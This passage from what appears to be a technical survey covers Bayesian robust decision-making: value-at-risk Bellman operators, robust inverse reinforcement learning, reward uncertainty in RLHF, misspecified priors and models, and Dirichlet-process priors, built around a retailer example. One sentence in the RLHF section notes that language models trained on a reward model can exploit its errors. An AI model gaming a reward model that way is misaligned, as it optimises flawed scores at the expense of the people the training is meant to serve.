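| Credible region for each holiday, each at 0.01 | 60.2 |

Fitted sets correspond to the third row. Their margin is less than half that of the credible regions but still almost six times as large as necessary. Most of the remaining excess comes from assuming bad luck on all ten holidays at once, as a rectangular adversary does. Dividing ε multiplies the margin by a further 1.8. The excess is smaller in a problem with few states, because the same error recurs at every visit and errors average out less.

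### Changing the shape instead of the size

Behzadian and colleagues keep the credible regions but change their shape. They prove that the loss from using a robust policy, compared with the best percentile policy, is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest span of any set. The span is the difference between the best and worst expected value that a set allows. Their algorithm therefore makes each ball narrow along the value function and lets it be wide in directions that hardly affect the return:

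1. Compute the value function under the posterior mean.
2. Find the credible radius for an ordinary ball.
3. Choose weights for the next states that reduce the span, with larger weights for states whose values are far from the middle of the range.
4. Recompute the radius with these weights, so that the ball again holds the required share of the posterior.

On five benchmarks at a 95 per cent level, the reshaped balls reduced the gap between the promised return and the best return under the posterior mean by a factor of 2.8 on average. The improvement was largest for balancing a pole on a cart, where the gap fell from 77 to 12 per cent of the best return. In an inventory problem, it fell only from 97 to 90 per cent. A frequentist version of the method reduced the gap by a factor of 1.6 on average.

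### The value-at-risk Bellman operator

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work without any explicit set. They put the quantile directly into the Bellman equation,

v(s) = max over a of VaR[ r(s, a) + γ p·v ],

where VaR is now a lower quantile, because high returns are good. It is the largest number that the expression in brackets reaches or exceeds with posterior probability 1 − α. Repeating three steps solves the equation:

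1. For each state and action, compute the expression in brackets for every posterior draw of p, using the current v.
2. Take the α-quantile of the results.
3. Give each state the value of its best action.

Unlike the fitted-set algorithm, this procedure always converges, because each round again shrinks errors by the factor γ. It recomputes the quantile whenever v changes, so no set is out of date. In effect, the adversary may choose any distribution whose expected value is at least the current quantile. In large samples, the margin for each step matches the benchmark in size, which is the same saving as in one-step problems.

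For a guarantee that holds with posterior probability 1 − ε, α must be ε divided by the number of states. It need not also be divided by the number of actions, because the final policy uses only one action in each state. Still, with 50 states and ε = 0.05, α is 0.001, and estimating that quantile from 1,000 draws would rely on the one or two worst draws. The method also has the excess shown in the third row of the holiday table, because it takes a bad quantile at every step. Lobo and colleagues say its main limitation is that it ignores correlations between states and actions.

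They compare the quantile with a credible ball in an example with one uncertain step. The process moves to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior for the three probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), and the tolerance is 0.2. If θ₃ is the probability of the bad state, the expected reward is 0.25 − 1.25θ₃, or 0.19 at the posterior mean.

The credible ball computed from 100 posterior draws has a radius of 0.277. Its worst distribution is (0.50, 0.32, 0.18), so the guaranteed reward is only 0.025. The paper reports a guaranteed reward of 0.17 for the direct quantile, but the exact figure is about 0.15. Under this posterior, θ₃ has a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 20, whose 80 per cent quantile is 1 − 0.2^(1/20) = 0.077.

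The ball does badly because most of the posterior uncertainty is about how probability is split between the two good states, and that split doesn't affect the reward. The radius has to be large enough to cover this uncertainty, and the adversary can then use all of it to move probability to the bad state. Behzadian and colleagues used the same example earlier and reported −0.06 for the ordinary ball and 0.16 for the reshaped one. The 0.16 must include some sampling or rounding error, since no 80 per cent credible region can guarantee more than the exact quantile.

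Lobo and colleagues then tested their operator on RiverSwim, an inventory problem with 30 stock levels, and a pest-control problem with 50 population levels. The pest-control problem appears twice in the table, with different numbers of posterior draws. The table shows the 5 per cent quantile of each policy's return across a separate set of posterior draws, so higher values are better.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Population, small version | Population |
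|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk operator | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Credible balls | 67.3 | 370 | −5,615 | −6,013 |
| Reshaped credible balls | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Soft-robust method | 61.8 | 461 | −3,647 | −6,933 |
| Frequentist sets (Hoeffding) | 51.5 | 0 | −8,648 | −9,127 |

The operator's advantage over credible sets is convincing only in the population problems. In RiverSwim the differences among the Bayesian sets are within the reported error, and in the inventory problem reshaping the balls recovers nearly all of the loss. The soft-robust method, which gives weight to the average return, did slightly better than the operator on inventory. At a tolerance of 0.3 it also beat the operator on RiverSwim and the larger population problem, although it has no guarantee. All the scores are quantiles over draws from the posterior, so they measure how well each method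 uses the posterior but not whether the posterior is right.

If data keep arriving while the policy runs, decisions can become less cautious. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that applying a risk measure to the posterior understates the true value on average, by an amount that grows with risk aversion and shrinks with data. In *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025), a simulated surveillance vehicle narrows its credible sets of possible threats as it observes each location. In the slowest case, it took about 5,200 steps to resolve all the threats. Until then, the robust value is a lower bound only if the sets still contain the true threats.

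### When the reward is unknown

In some problems the decision-maker knows how actions change the state but not what the rewards should be. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from demonstrations by an expert. The Bayesian version starts with a prior over reward functions and usually assumes that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the best return available after taking that action, and β measures how reliably the expert picks good actions. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour, so the posterior often stays wide.

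Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions. A policy's return is Σ u(s, a) r(s, a), where u(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The return is linear in the rewards, so one can evaluate a policy under each posterior draw of the whole reward function without splitting ε among the state-action pairs or assuming a rectangular adversary.

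Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

λ × (average return) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk),

where the second term is the average return over the worst share of posterior draws. Optimising the value at risk itself would be NP-hard even here, but this objective leads to a linear program. At λ = 0, the policy is optimal against the set of reward functions built from posterior draws with capped weights, as in the one-step case. At λ = 1, it ignores risk.

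One of their tests uses a machine that ages through four states. Repairs are expensive, while the cost of doing nothing is usually low but occasionally very high. With 2,000 draws from the prior and the worst 1 per cent as the tail, the policy for λ = 1 never repairs the machine. The policy for λ = 0 sometimes repairs it in the second and third states and always does so in the fourth. Policies for intermediate values of λ have a slightly lower average return but much better results in the tail.

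In another test, a demonstration crosses only white cells of a grid, which leaves the penalty for red cells unclear. Maximising the worst-case return produced a policy that cuts through one red cell, since white cells might also carry a penalty and a short path limits the total. When performance was measured relative to the demonstrator instead, the most cautious policy avoided red cells altogether. The robust choice under the same posterior can therefore be to enter a red cell or to avoid it, depending on the performance measure. The paper states that its method does not guarantee safety, and the method cannot protect against a reward function that the posterior leaves out.

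Later work makes the approach practical for larger problems. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and unknown dynamics. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) first infer a posterior over Q-values and then derive the rewards from it, which avoids solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. Their method learns from raw Atari pixels, and they use the posterior to find risk-averse policies and to choose which demonstration to request next.

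Language models raise a similar problem. Developers commonly train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses and then train the language model to score well on it, which can reward responses that exploit the reward model's errors. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a distribution. An adversary may shift this distribution at a price of β times the KL divergence, where β is now the weight that training already places on staying close to the original language model. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the worst-case score is

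μ − σ²/(2β).

With β = 0.5, a response with a mean score of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 drops to 4. One with a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 drops only to 4.76 and becomes the better choice. Common rules for combining several reward models, such as taking their average or their minimum, are limiting cases of the same general formula. The formula's accuracy depends on the estimate of σ. According to the paper, a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

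Such ensembles are still the most common source of uncertainty estimates, according to the survey in *RewardUQ* (2026), which also covers normal approximations to the posterior of a single model. Other recent papers use the posterior for other purposes. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses it to choose which comparisons to ask people for, and leaves using it to train the policy to future work. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over the reward functions that could explain a language model's behaviour, and treats a wide posterior as a sign that the behaviour is not enough to identify what the model is optimising.

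## Checking what the prior and the model rule out

More data will not restore a parameter that a retailer's prior excludes or an outcome that her model excludes. She can therefore check, before collecting any data, what her ambiguity set will leave out however large she makes it. The prior, the family of distributions and the list of possible outcomes can each create gaps, and a larger set can close some of these gaps further than others.

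### Why zero stays zero

Let B be a region of parameters to which the prior Π gives probability zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, write Bayes' rule in a form that covers whole regions. In the notation used so far, with p(ξᵢ | θ) for the probability or density of the i-th observation, it is

Pr(B | S) = ∫_B ∏ p(ξᵢ | θ) dΠ(θ) / ∫ ∏ p(ξᵢ | θ) dΠ(θ).

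The proof takes three steps:

1. The numerator adds up the likelihood over B, weighted by the prior. The prior gives B no weight, so the sum is zero however well the parameters in B fit the data.
2. The denominator is positive unless the data are impossible under practically every parameter the prior allows. The posterior probability of B is therefore zero.
3. Everything outside B then has posterior probability one, so it is a credible region at every level, including 100 per cent. Lowering ε never forces any part of B into the set.

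The argument concerns regions of θ rather than single values. Under a uniform prior, each value has probability zero but is still in the prior's support, because every interval around it has positive probability.

The practical advice that follows from this is to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are true or false by logic. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of one in a million, so that samples brought back by astronauts could change his mind. Evidence can raise a small probability close to 1 but can't raise a probability of zero, because each independent observation multiplies the odds. If each observation is twice as likely when the unlikely hypothesis is true,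 a prior probability of one in a million becomes 51 per cent after 20 observations and 99.9 per cent after 30.

A convex ambiguity set can still contain parameters that the prior excludes. Suppose the shop's owner is sure that her stock-out rate is either 0.1 or 0.5, and the data leave the two equally likely. At ε = 0.1, a convex set with the posterior guarantee must contain everything from 0.1 to 0.5, including values she has ruled out, such as 0.3. Convexity adds the values between the two she considers possible, but the guarantee never requires the set to extend above 0.5. The ellipsoid based on Cantelli's inequality may extend further, because it reaches three posterior standard deviations in each direction. This excess comes from the looseness of the bound and disappears as the posterior concentrates.

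### What a larger ball can reach

Unlike sets of parameters, divergence balls around posterior-weighted models can include distributions that the prior or the model family excludes. The table gives an example of each kind of exclusion. Its last column shows the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model on which the posterior concentrates. A ball around that model must have at least this radius to contain the true distribution.

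| What excludes the truth | Example | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|
| The prior's support | Normal losses with standard deviation 1. The prior keeps the mean between 0 and 1, but it is 2. | 0.5 |
| The family | Normal losses with an assumed standard deviation of 1. The true one is 3. | 2.9 |
| The list of outcomes | Demand of 10, 15 or 20 units. A week of 30 is possible. | infinite |

The finite radii allow large errors in the mean loss. A ball of radius r around a normal model lets the mean loss rise by √(2r) standard deviations, which is 1 at r = 0.5 and 2.4 at r = 2.9. To include a distribution with the right mean and a larger spread, the retailer also has to plan for a mean loss that is wrong by 2.4 standard deviations.

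As she enlarges the set, she may also include worse distributions before she includes the true one. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, fit a normal model to data that are one-fifth outliers. They compare the true distribution with a deliberately bad alternative whose mean is too high. The average divergence from the posterior's models is 0.42 for the true distribution and 0.17 for the bad alternative, because the outliers have pulled the posterior towards the alternative. Any expected-divergence set large enough to contain the true distribution therefore also contains the bad alternative.

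No radius is large enough to account for an outcome that has zero probability under the model, such as the shop's week of 30 units. Every distribution Q in a KL ball around P must be absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. Shapiro and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of the balls, and Dellaporta and colleagues point out that it applies to both of their own earlier sets.

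It restricts the expected-divergence set more than the predictive ball. If demand is uniform between zero and an unknown maximum θ, and the largest demand on record is 20, the posterior covers values of θ from 20 upwards. Some of these models allow a demand of 25, so the posterior predictive does too, and the predictive ball can include distributions that allow it. The expected-divergence set excludes those distributions, because they are infinitely far from every model with θ between 20 and 25. Those models have positive posterior weight, so the average divergence is infinite. The same argument applies to any demand above 20, so the set contains only distributions that never exceed 20. It leaves out every uniform model with a maximum above 20, although the posterior puts all its weight on those models.

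Gupta's KL set puts the centre μ first in the divergence, so the divergence stays finite when θ gives positive probability to an outcome that μ excludes. A new outcome with probability δ adds only −log(1 − δ) to it. His sets still cannot include such an outcome, but only because he defines θ as a vector of probabilities for the listed scenarios.

Under a normal model any loss is possible, but the thin tails have nearly the same effect as ruling out extreme losses. Suppose the retailer models weekly losses as normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, but one week in 200 actually brings a loss of about 1,000. Such a week lies 90 standard deviations from the mean. The divergence is about 0.005 × 90²/2, or 20, which is 200 times the radius of 0.1 used for this retailer earlier. Within a ball of that radius, such weeks can have a frequency of at most about one in 40,000.

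### A scenario that nobody listed

Suppose the retailer with 20 scenarios and 200 weeks of records has to choose between two supply contracts. Contract A gains 1 in each of the 20 scenarios but loses 10,000 if the supplier fails. Supplier failure is not one of her 20 scenarios, and it happens with probability 0.005 in any week. Contract B gains 0.9 whatever happens.

Every distribution over the 20 listed scenarios gives contract A a mean gain of exactly 1, so its worst-case mean is 1 for every ambiguity set she could build from them. Contract B has a worst-case mean of 0.9. She chooses A at every radius, and with a credible region just as with the smaller sets. The true mean of A is

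0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 10,000 ≈ −49.

Her records may well give no warning. The probability that 200 weeks pass without a supplier failure is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 0.37.

A sensitivity check on the finished model would not help her either, because everything computed inside the chosen family assumes that the true distribution belongs to it. Gupta states this as his first assumption. Gotoh and colleagues propose two measures of how fragile a decision is. For the usual smooth divergences, one is proportional to the standard deviation of the expected cost across the posterior, and the other to the standard deviation of the cost within each model, averaged over the posterior. They show that the second measure is zero when the cost is constant over all outcomes the model allows. Contract A's gain is constant over those outcomes, so both measures are zero and A looks perfectly robust.

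Now suppose that she adds supplier failure to the list, with a pseudo-count of 1 like the other scenarios, and that the 200 weeks contain no failure. The posterior mean of its probability is 1/221, about 0.0045, and the expected gain from contract A is

(220 − 10,000)/221 ≈ −44.

Contract B is now better by a wide margin even without an ambiguity set. Adding the KL set at ε = 0.1 widens the gap, because it allows the probability of supplier failure to be as high as 2.2 per cent.

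The exact pseudo-count hardly matters. Contract A is better only if the probability of failure is below about 1 in 100,000, so after 200 weeks without a failure, any pseudo-count above 0.0022 leads to contract B. With a pseudo-count of 1, A would become the better choice again only after about 100,000 weeks without a failure. Leaving a scenario off the list gives it a pseudo-count of exactly zero, and changing that zero to a small number affects the decision far more than any later adjustment. By comparison, the priors that put too much weight on one month did limited damage in Gupta's portfolio tests, because every month kept some weight.

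If the supplier does fail during the 200 weeks and failure is not on the list, the likelihood of the records is zero for every θ, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart set the result to zero by convention, but that leaves the retailer without a posterior. An unlisted outcome is therefore easier to notice than a wrong prior or family, which keeps producing a normal-looking posterior however many weeks she records. But she has to record the week of the failure accurately. If someone files it under the nearest listed scenario or deletes it as an outlier, the calculation runs without error and contract A comes out best again.

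### How optimisation finds the gap

She may be more likely to choose a contract with a hidden loss of this kind than if she picked at random, because she picks the one with the best worst case, and the worst case includes only losses that occur inside the set.

Suppliers and insurers pay people to accept risk, so a decision that is exposed to an unlisted loss often earns a little more in the listed scenarios. Suppose the retailer puts a share x of her business under contract A and the rest under B. Her gain in every listed scenario is 0.9 + 0.1x, so the robust solution is x = 1, even though her true mean gain is about 0.9 − 49.9x, which is highest at x = 0. Under the robust solution, she takes on as much of the hidden risk as the constraints permit, and if she could sign several contracts like A, she would sign all of them.

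The optimizer's curse works in a similar way, but its errors are random and shrink as data accumulate. An ambiguity set is a sensible defence against them. The error about contract A, however, is the same in every sample without a failure, and a larger set can make it more harmful. Suppose a third contract, C, has an estimated mean gain of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1 across the listed scenarios, and also gains 1.2 if the supplier fails.

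- With no ambiguity set, she compares 1.2 with 1 and chooses C.
- With the KL set, the margin is about 0.145, so the worst-case mean of C is 1.055 and she still chooses C.
- With the 90 per cent credible region, the margin is 0.35, the worst-case mean of C falls to 0.85, and she chooses A.

Only the most cautious of these three methods leads to the ruinous contract. It penalizes C for variation that she can see in her scenarios, but it doesn't penalize A, which has no such variation. Portfolios and supply chains can have the same problem when the steadiest returns in the records come from exposure to something the records do not contain.

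### More data and a wrong model

When the data come from a distribution P outside the model, Bayes' rule still compares the parameters it has. For two parameters θ* and θ with positive prior density, the law of large numbers gives

(1/N) log( p(θ* | S) / p(θ | S) ) → KL(P, P_θ) − KL(P, P_θ*).

The prior adds a fixed amount to the log posterior odds, and after division by N that amount shrinks to zero as N grows. So the odds in favor of the parameter whose distribution is closer to P in KL divergence grow exponentially with N. If the two divergences differ by 0.05, the odds after 200 observations are typically about e¹⁰, or 22,000 to one.

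Robert Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that the posterior ends up confined to a set of parameters that depends on the model, the prior's support and the true distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in 2006 that the posterior concentrates near the points of the prior's support with the smallest divergence, and derived how fast it does so. Shapiro and colleagues later gave a proof under conditions that are easier to check, such as a bounded parameter space and a prior density bounded away from zero.

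These results offer little guidance on unlisted outcomes. Kleijn and van der Vaart require the smallest divergence to be finite, and Shapiro and colleagues require every model to give each possible outcome a positive density. The shop with a week of 30 units meets neither condition.

Even where the divergence is finite, the posterior may not settle on one parameter value. Berk's limiting set can contain several, and he gives an example in which the posterior never converges. Suppose the owner is sure that mean demand is either 9 or 11, with a standard deviation of 1, while the true mean is 10. Both candidates are equally far from the truth, so the log odds between them follow a random walk. After 100 observations the log odds have a standard deviation of 20, and in 82 per cent of samples she will be more than 99 per cent certain of one candidate. Chance determines which one, and more data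 may make her just as certain of the other.

Positive prior probability near the closest distribution is also not always enough for the posterior to concentrate there, as Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by example in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes simulations with a family that is not convex, meaning that mixtures of its members may lie outside it. The posterior spread over several members whose mixture was closer to the truth than any single member. This exception does not arise for a scenario list, because a mixture of distributions over the list is itself a distribution over the list.

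With the prior that keeps the mean loss between 0 and 1, the posterior does settle, but on the wrong answer if the true mean is outside that interval. Suppose the prior is uniform on the interval, the standard deviation is known to be 1 and the true mean is 2. After N = 100 observations with an average of about 2, the posterior density is highest at 1 and, near that edge, falls by a factor of about e for every 0.01 below it. The highest-density region containing 95 per cent of the posterior probability runs from about 0.97 to 1.

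This region is in the wrong place and much too narrow. A correct analysis of the same data gives an interval from 1.80 to 2.20, which is 13 times as wide and would need more than 17,000 observations to become as narrow. The wrong region also shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N, because the data push the posterior against the edge of the prior's support. With 10,000 observations it would run from 0.9997 to 1. If the retailer had used a normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, which puts 95 per cent of its weight between 0 and 1, her posterior mean would be 1.79 after 100 observations and 1.98 after 1,000.

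None of this violates the posterior feasibility guarantee. If she promises that her mean loss will not exceed 1, the promise has posterior probability one even though it is false. Gupta's large-sample results, however, fail because they rely on a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem that requires a positive prior density at the true parameter. His benchmark then no longer fairly measures how small a set can safely be.

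### Right centre, wrong width

A wrong family can also leave the centre of the set correct and spoil only its size. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the simplest example. The model is normal with unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1, but the true standard deviation is σ. The posterior concentrates on the true mean, and its 95 per cent credible interval extends 1.96/√N on each side of the sample average. The sample average itself varies with a standard deviation of σ/√N. The interval therefore covers the true mean with probability

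Pr( |Z| ≤ 1.96/σ ),

where Z is a standard normal variable. At σ = 3 this is 49 per cent. It is 67 per cent at σ = 2 and more than 99.9 per cent at σ = 0.5, so the error can go either way. N does not appear in the formula, which means that a thousand times as much data would give a much narrower interval with the same 49 per cent coverage.

The general result has the same form. With one parameter, let V be the curvature of the KL divergence at the closest parameter, and let J be the variance, at that parameter, of the slope of the log-likelihood for a single observation. The posterior variance approaches 1/(NV), while the variance of the estimate over repeated samples approaches J/(NV²). The two agree when the model is correct, because then J = V. In the example, V = 1 and J = 9. Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich variance because, with several parameters, the matrix J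 stands between two copies of the inverse of V. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves normal limits for correct and misspecified models without the usual smoothness conditions, provided that the log-likelihood and the log prior density are concave in the parameter.

Small ambiguity sets can absorb less of this error than large ones. The table applies this error to a plan the retailer fixed in advance, in a normal model with 19 unknown means and ε = 0.1, and shows how often the true mean loss exceeds the worst case over the set in repeated samples.

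| Set | Margin in posterior standard deviations | Failures if the assumed spread is right | Failures if the true spread is three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1.28 | 10% | 33% |
| Ellipsoid from Cantelli's inequality | 3.0 | 0.13% | 16% |
| Credible region | 5.2 | about 1 in 10 million | 4% |

The oversized credible region still keeps failures below 10 per cent, although nobody designed it to allow for a wrong spread. Someone who moves to a smaller set to save margin gives up this protection, and so should be surer of the family. The protection is unreliable, however, because with one unknown mean instead of 19, the credible region would extend only 1.64 standard deviations and fail in 29 per cent of samples.

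Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of a wrong prior fades as the sample grows, but more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood. He also explains why the closest distribution in KL divergence can be a poor one to plan with. Minimising the divergence means minimising the average of −log p(ξ | θ), and this term is enormous for any observation that is nearly impossible under the model. A few outliers or a small change in the tails of the model can therefore move the closest parameter a long way.

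Still, a wrong family does no harm to a decision that depends only on something the family gets right. A normal model with unknown mean and variance converges to the true mean and variance of any distribution for which both are finite. In the long run, it can therefore be used safely to limit the mean loss, but not extreme losses. If losses are in fact exponential with a mean of 1, the fitted normal distribution puts the 99 per cent quantile at 3.33, but losses exceed that level 3.6 per cent of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart make a similar point in the 2006 paper, showing that a regression model that assumes normal errors still leads to the right regression function when the errors are not normal.

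### Which gaps frequentist sets share

A confidence region based on a parametric family uses no prior, so it isn't limited to the values a prior allows. In the example with a true mean loss of 2, the usual interval runs from 1.80 to 2.20. If the retailer insists that the mean lies between 0 and 1, she can see that something is wrong because the interval doesn't overlap her range. The Bayesian region runs from 0.97 to 1, which is inside her range, so she can't see the conflict from it.

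A frequentist who uses the same model family as a Bayesian rules out the same distributions. Kleijn and van der Vaart note in the 2012 paper that the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the same closest parameter as the posterior, so a frequentist who fits an exponential distribution to the truncated normal demand of the earlier inventory test would also settle on an order of 16.7 units instead of 17.4. The sandwich variance, a standard frequentist correction, can fix the width of a confidence interval but not a wrong centre. It gives the interval the right coverage for the closest parameter, and in the example with an assumed spread of 1 and a true spread of 3, it restores 95 per cent coverage of the mean.

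Gupta observes that the divergence sets in the frequentist literature also assume a known, finite list of outcomes. With 20 scenarios on that list, a frequentist chooses contract A, as the Bayesian does.

If supplier failure is on the list of scenarios but has not happened yet, the prior can even be an advantage. A KL ball around the observed frequencies gives every unobserved scenario a probability of zero, so a frequentist who uses one still prefers contract A, while the Bayesian with a pseudo-count of 1 prefers B. Other frequentist methods avoid this problem. For example, the exact 90 per cent upper limit for an event that has not occurred in 200 weeks is 1.1 per cent, and at that probability contract A has a mean gain of about −113, so a frequentist who uses this limit also prefers B.

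Distribution-free sets avoid the exclusions made by the prior and the model family. A Wasserstein ball around the data can also include distributions that put probability on unobserved outcomes. If all recorded demands are at most 20 units, moving a probability of 0.005 from 20 to 60 uses 0.005 × 40 = 0.2 units of radius. But someone still has to specify what a demand of 60 would cost. A supplier failure is not a level of demand, so a ball of demand distributions leaves it out at any radius. The retailer has to add it to the description of what can happen, as she would to a list.

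These sets also rely on the sample being representative of the future. The usual guarantees treat the weeks as independent draws from one distribution. Suppose instead that market conditions change only every nine weeks, and that each week's outcome repeats until they do. Then 200 weeks of records carry about as much information as 22 independent ones, standard errors are three times as large as the formulas imply, and a nominal 95 per cent interval covers the true value about 49 per cent of the time. This problem affects Bayesian and frequentist methods alike, even when they assume no parametric family.

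A change after the last observation is harder still. The upper limit of 1.1 per cent for supplier failure assumes that next year's supplier is as reliable as last year's. If the supplier takes on heavy debt and the weekly probability of failure rises to 3 per cent, the record of 200 weeks without a failure is still accurate but out of date. The retailer may know about the debt from the news and can include that knowledge in a prior, but a method that uses only the sample cannot take it into account.

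## Widening a set that may exclude the truth

A retailer who suspects that her prior or model excludes the truth can test both against her records before she widens the set. Testing can reveal some faults quickly, but it cannot reveal an event that has not happened yet. To protect against such an event, she has to change what the set can contain, and each way of doing so has its own drawback.

### Testing the model and the prior

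A posterior predictive check compares the records with data that the fitted model would produce:

1. Draw a parameter from the posterior.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size from the model with that parameter.
3. Compute some feature of the simulated data, such as the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean.
4. Repeat many times, and see where the same feature of the real records falls.

In the earlier inventory test, the model was exponential, with a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 1, while true demand was a truncated normal with a ratio of 0.62. With 100 weeks of records, the simulated ratio rarely falls below 0.8, so the check detects the wrong family almost every time. With 20 weeks, the simulated ratio varies by about 0.2 either way, and the check is often inconclusive.

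Whether the model passes a check depends on the feature checked, so it makes sense to check features that matter for the decision. A check on the mean would pass, because the model adjusts its mean to fit the data. A check on the share of weeks with demand above 17 units, which is close to the best order, would usually pass too, because the model puts this share at 27 per cent and the true share is 29 per cent. That is reassuring, since the model, though wrong, misses the best order by less than one unit.

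A check for conflict between prior and data simulates from the prior instead of the posterior. The prior in the example restricts the mean to between 0 and 1, but the true mean is 2. Under this prior, the average of 100 observations should almost never exceed 1.3. The observed average is about 2, ten standard errors above the highest mean the prior allows. The credible region from 0.97 to 1 did not reveal this conflict. If the true mean were 1.1, the average would typically be only one standard error too high, and 100 observations would be too few to detect the conflict.

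Posterior predictive checks use the same records to fit the model and to test it, which makes the model look better than it is. Held-out records avoid this. Suppose the retailer sets a loss limit that she expects to exceed in 5 per cent of weeks, and holds out a year of data. If the true rate is 5 per cent, she has a 4 per cent chance of seeing six or more breaches in 52 weeks, so six would be good evidence against the model. But if the true rate is 10 per cent, her chance of seeing six or more is only 42 per cent, so a year of held-out data would probably miss a doubled breach rate.

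The rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has not yet been observed. If an event has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in N independent observations is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after N observations without the event, its probability may still be as high as about 3/N. For supplier failure after 200 weeks, that is 1.5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failure is rare enough for contract A to be the better choice, she would need about 300,000 weeks without one, or nearly 5,800 years.

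The rule also applies to the total probability of all the outcomes she has not thought of. If she drew up her 20 scenarios before looking at the records and each of the 200 weeks matched one of them, that total may still be 1.5 per cent. But the rule does not measure how bad those outcomes would be, and it assumes that the future resembles the past.

### A prior over whole distributions

A scenario list gives probability only to the outcomes on it, whereas a Dirichlet process is a prior over distributions on whatever range of outcomes the user chooses. She supplies a base measure p₀, her prior guess at the distribution, and a concentration α, the number of observations that guess is worth. If she divides the outcomes into any finite number of groups A₁, …, A_k, the groups' probabilities have a Dirichlet distribution with parameters αp₀(A₁), …, αp₀(A_k).

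Each group's probability then updates as the shop's did, so the posterior is centred on

α/(α + N) × base measure + N/(α + N) × observed distribution.

The prior's total weight is now α regardless of how many outcomes are possible, whereas with a uniform prior on a list of scenarios, it grew with each one added.

Suppose the shop's owner takes α = 2 and a base measure that is uniform on the whole numbers from 0 to 40. After her ten weeks of records, the base measure has a weight of one sixth. The predicted probability of a week of 30 units is about 0.4 per cent, and that of demand above 20 is about 8 per cent, although she has never seen demand that high. A week of 60 units still has probability zero. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state that the posterior's support consists of all distributions whose support lies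 inside the centre's support. The base measure therefore now determines which outcomes are possible, apart from those already in the records.

The prior also determines how probable the unseen outcomes are. Suppose the retailer takes α = 1 and gives supplier failure a base probability of one twentieth. After 200 weeks without a failure, the posterior mean probability of failure is 0.025 per cent, which is enough to make contract B the better choice. But the posterior's 95 per cent quantile is only about 0.13 per cent, less than a tenth of the rule of three's upper bound. A small base probability is therefore a strong assumption about a rare event. To match the rule, αp₀ would have to be about 1.

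### Two ways to add robustness

Gupta proves the theorems on smaller sets for distributions determined by a finite list of numbers, so they do not directly apply to other distributions. Work on Dirichlet processes has added robustness in other ways.

Bariletto and Ho apply a convex, increasing function φ to the expected cost before averaging, and solve

min over x of the posterior average of φ(expected cost of x).

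Suppose two distributions are equally likely. One plan loses 100 on average under both, and another loses 80 on average under the first and 120 under the second. A plain average ranks the plans equally. Convexity gives the extra loss of 20 under the second distribution more weight than the 20 saved under the first, so the steadier plan ranks higher.

For an exponential φ, the problem is equivalent to a game against an adversary who may reweight the posterior, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence. With β = 20, the second plan has a worst-case value of 108.7, against 100 for the first. The penalty vanishes as β approaches zero, but even then the adversary can't move weight to distributions that the posterior excludes.

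As data accumulate, this protection shrinks faster than that of the earlier sets. For a roughly normal posterior, the penalty is the posterior variance of the expected cost divided by 2β, which shrinks like 1/N, while the margins of the near-optimal sets shrink like 1/√N. A user who wants a fixed probability of failure therefore has to keep lowering β. For losses with a standard deviation of 10 and α = 1, matching the large-sample benchmark at a tolerance of 0.1 takes β = 0.27 after 200 weeks and β = 0.14 after 800.

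Even without the convex function, the base measure has a stabilising effect. In linear regression with coefficients c, squared error and a standard normal base measure, the expected error under the base measure is 1 + |c|². Adding this with weight α/N to the average error in the data gives ridge regression, the standard method of penalising large coefficients. Bariletto and Ho prove that their criterion converges to the value under the true distribution, assuming independent data and a bounded, continuous cost. The assumption of a bounded cost is restrictive for a retailer that does not know its worst possible loss.

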